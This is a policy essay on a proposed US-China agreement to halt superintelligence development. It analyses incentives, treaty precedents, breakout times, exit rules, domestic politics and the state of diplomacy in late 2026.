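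If only one government became convinced, it could try to pay the other to stop. Suppose the confident government is the one in the first row of the table, for which violation is worth 36.5 in the weak regime. The worried government sees a 20 percent chance that the same project would escape control and cause it a loss of 300. With a 15 percent chance that others stop the project, the worried government's expected loss is 51. Any payment worth between 36.5 and 51 would leave both better off by their own estimates. However, the confident government would have reason to exaggerate its confidence, and other states might start projects in the hope of being paid. The payments would also have to continue, because a government could take the money and resume work later.

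### What members would keep and share

The NPT combines its ban with a benefit. Article IV recognises each member's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to halt AI development, with a preamble modelled on the NPT's. Under this agreement, members could keep using existing AI, and companies would still own the chips they moved into monitored facilities. The plan also mentions pooled resources, so that a country could share in the benefits of AI without paying for its own full programme.

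A benefit that a country would lose if caught violating the halt deters it as much as a punishment of equal value. The threat to withdraw the benefit may also be more credible, because refusing to sell a country more chips harms the supplier much less than a war or a broad trade embargo would. But the threat is weaker if the loss is gradual. A country with 50,000 chips that each lasted five years would lose only about 10,000 a year under an embargo on new chips. If it used models running in other members' data centres, they could cut off its access the same day. This would strengthen the threat, but the country would have to trust the others not to cut it off in an unrelated dispute.

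The nuclear bargain also has two weaknesses that an AI agreement could inherit. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries which received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced security threats. Other scholars dispute how much of this the assistance caused, but it does give a country trained people and useful equipment. The inference-only chips proposed for the hardwired pause would be safer to share than ordinary AI chips because they are designed only to run existing models. The other weakness is that countries outside the agreement may get the benefits anyway. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their export rules, although it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty.

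Benefits would influence the United States and China less than they would smaller states, because both have their own AI companies and chip designers. Washington could still offer Beijing better chips for running existing models, on condition that inspectors supervised the chips. US policy has been moving the other way. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on chips, including those Chinese firms rent abroad. Bessent said in the article that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. If China succeeds, the offer of better chips will lose much of its value.

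### Whether compliance protects a state

Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in December 2003. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In February 2011 Libyans rose up against him. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO bombed his army for seven months, and rebels killed him in October.

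NATO intervened because of Gaddafi's attacks on the uprising, and his nuclear programme had been far from producing a bomb, so keeping it might not have saved him. But in March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya had been disarmed so that it could be invaded. When President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, held up Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, the North Koreans threatened to cancel a summit.

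Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its territory when it became independent in 1991, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996 and received fuel for its nuclear power stations in return. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

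In the Budapest Memorandum, Washington and London promised to consult, and to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. They did not commit to fight for Ukraine. Keeping the warheads would have been difficult, since Ukraine could not readily use or maintain them and would have faced isolation. Still, Ukraine got the reactor fuel it was promised, while Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Governments considering a halt would have good reason to prefer benefits they receive while they comply over promises about what a great power will do in 20 years.

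The United States and China have less to fear from a halt than Libya and Ukraine had from disarming, because they would keep their nuclear weapons. They would mostly need assurance that they would not be falsely accused and that the other was not cheating. A smaller country would have more to worry about, including losing promised benefits despite complying. Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018 while it was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. Although an AI agreement could not guarantee a member protection in every dispute, it could guarantee that no member would lose its chips or its access to AI until inspectors had confirmed a violation, and that the member would be compensated if the finding later proved wrong.

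### What the leader gives up

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, though not at once. The limit on training is so far below Astra's scale that Chinese companies could not legally train a model to match it. But the United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, and over a long halt Chinese manufacturers might also close the gap in chips. A leader that expects its position to weaken has a reason to break out early, while it is still ahead. The trailing country would be tempted to cheat at the start to avoid spending decades with worse AI.

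Equal limits on training capacity would reduce both temptations. Suppose the United States had ten million H100-equivalents and China had one million. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could do as much training in a year as China could in ten. Now suppose each kept only 100,000 chips capable of training and converted the rest to run existing models. Either would then need about 140 days for a run the size of Astra's. The United States would give up 99 percent of its training capacity and China 90 percent. In return, Washington would have almost five months to respond to a Chinese breakout instead of two weeks.

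The United States could also sell Chinese users access to its existing models without handing over the weights. China would then lose less by being behind, and American companies would earn some money. Neither measure would satisfy a leader who regards the race as winner-takes-all. Trump said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

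### Six stages towards a halt

Two governments that distrust each other could begin with steps that cost them little. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, start tracking chips and fund research on verification.
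2. Officials set up secure communication channels. Each year the two countries confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centres, and they tell each other in advance about large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test methods of checking what chips are doing.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
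6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The early stages would let each government learn whether the other keeps small promises before it relies on a large one. They would also produce the lists of chips and data centres that inspectors need later. But nothing limits training until the fourth stage. Scher and colleagues note that the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time, making the limits in the draft useless. A temporary cap on the largest training runs during the second stage would make a long negotiation less dangerous, although the two countries would have to agree on it before they had tested much of the verification.

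### How a halt would end

The draft agreement has unlimited duration. The accompanying paper suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a long record of success in alignment research, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Any further development would then take place in a cautious project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

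A fixed end date could encourage cheating. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does best by racing in the final year, because it has no future cooperation to lose. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year of the halt. In a stag hunt, a government that trusts its rival still prefers restraint in the final year, so the agreement need not collapse. But even then, both countries would want to stockpile training chips as the date approached. The hardwired pause, planned for about ten years, could have this problem.

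A government that expects great benefits from superintelligence would find it hard to accept a halt with no prospect of ending. Suppose the halt ended after ten years with a joint project, and the government's share was worth 40 to it then. If it discounted the future by 5 percent a year, the share would be worth about 24 today. If violators forfeited their shares, the gain from violating the weak regime rather than complying would fall from 36.5 to 12.5. If the wait were 20 years, the share would be worth about 14 today and losing it would be less of a deterrent.

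Ending the halt once certain conditions are met, and following it with a joint project, therefore seems better than setting a fixed end date or having no end at all. Somebody would still have to judge whether researchers had met the conditions, and a government eager to resume could fund scientists who believed the conditions had been met. The draft also lets either the United States or China block a change. The parties could ease the limits in steps, for example by allowing one jointly supervised training run ten times larger than before and then testing the result. If the model behaved badly, they could stop there. The review conferences that the draft requires every three years would be a natural time to decide on each step.

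### How members could leave

The draft allows a member to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms treaties. It requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for making a departing member give up its large clusters. They want leaving to be difficult because one country's departure could lead others to leave.

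Very strict exit rules might keep governments from joining. Above all, the notice period must be longer than the breakout time, and inspectors must stay until the period ends. Twelve months is more than twice the five-month breakout time in the earlier example. The agreement should treat expelling inspectors during that period as a violation in itself. It could also let a departing state keep some benefits while it surrenders its chips on schedule, since a state that lost everything on the first day would have less reason to cooperate.

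Nobody could make the United States or China surrender its chips, but the rules could slow any restart of training. Scher and colleagues suggest putting important equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it, or building chips that stop working unless several parties renew their licences. Neither Beijing nor Washington would be likely to accept licences that the other could refuse to renew in a trade dispute. In a milder version, each country would store only the networking equipment that joins its chips into large training clusters, and the other would seal it. If reinstalling that equipment took four months, the breakout time would rise from five months to nine.

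### Companies, elections and voters

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. Much of that value depends on investors expecting more capable models. A binding halt could still suit some AI companies better than a voluntary one, because it would also stop their competitors and let them sell their current models without paying to develop new ones. Chipmakers that expect demand to grow rapidly would have more to lose.

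Companies may resist a halt more as investment grows, which is a reason to agree on one early. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed plans to sell shares to the public. The cancellation shows that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But if many voters owned shares in OpenAI, a halt would directly reduce their savings.

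A halt would also have to survive changes of government. Over 20 years the United States would hold five presidential elections. If each had a 90 percent chance of producing a president who kept the agreement, the agreement would have about a 59 percent chance of surviving all five. Ratification by two-thirds of the Senate would make the commitment more serious, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties the Senate approved, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and analysts think this limits what Trump can deliver to China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). China has no comparable elections, but Xi is 73, and his successor might also reconsider the agreement.

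Public opinion gives supporters of a halt some encouragement. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, a view shared by 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

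The poll's published results don't include a question about a halt or a treaty. Someone who wants slower AI development may worry mainly about jobs, and may change their mind if a halt lowers their pension or seems to help China. The poll suggests American politicians could restrain AI without defying most voters, but it gives little evidence of what voters would sacrifice to punish a violator.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

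The United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Two days before Trump and Xi met in November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

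Trump and Xi discussed AI at a meeting of about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Press accounts of the summit describe no separate working session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange between officials took place. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its account, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

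The agreement on military decisions could prevent some accidents, but it concerns how armed forces use AI, so either country could keep it while building superintelligence. Bessent also said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the race was a separate matter.

Trump has sent mixed signals about AI regulation. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Shenzhen summit. That same day, Fox News reported that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He described the rules he had in mind as moderate.

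The companies have asked for more than the government has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Pointer reports that major AI companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. Outside evaluators could supply some of the evidence that governments need, but neither commitment includes a penalty for companies that break it.

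An enforceable halt is a long way off. The United States and China have no agreed limit on training, no inspectors in each other's data centres and no penalties for exceeding a limit, and neither has said it wants to stop. The two governments have completed parts of the first two stages of the scheme proposed by Scher and colleagues, with a narrow joint declaration and the beginnings of a communication channel. They have not announced any promise to tell each other about large training runs, which is also part of the second stage, and the scheme does not restrict training until the fourth stage.
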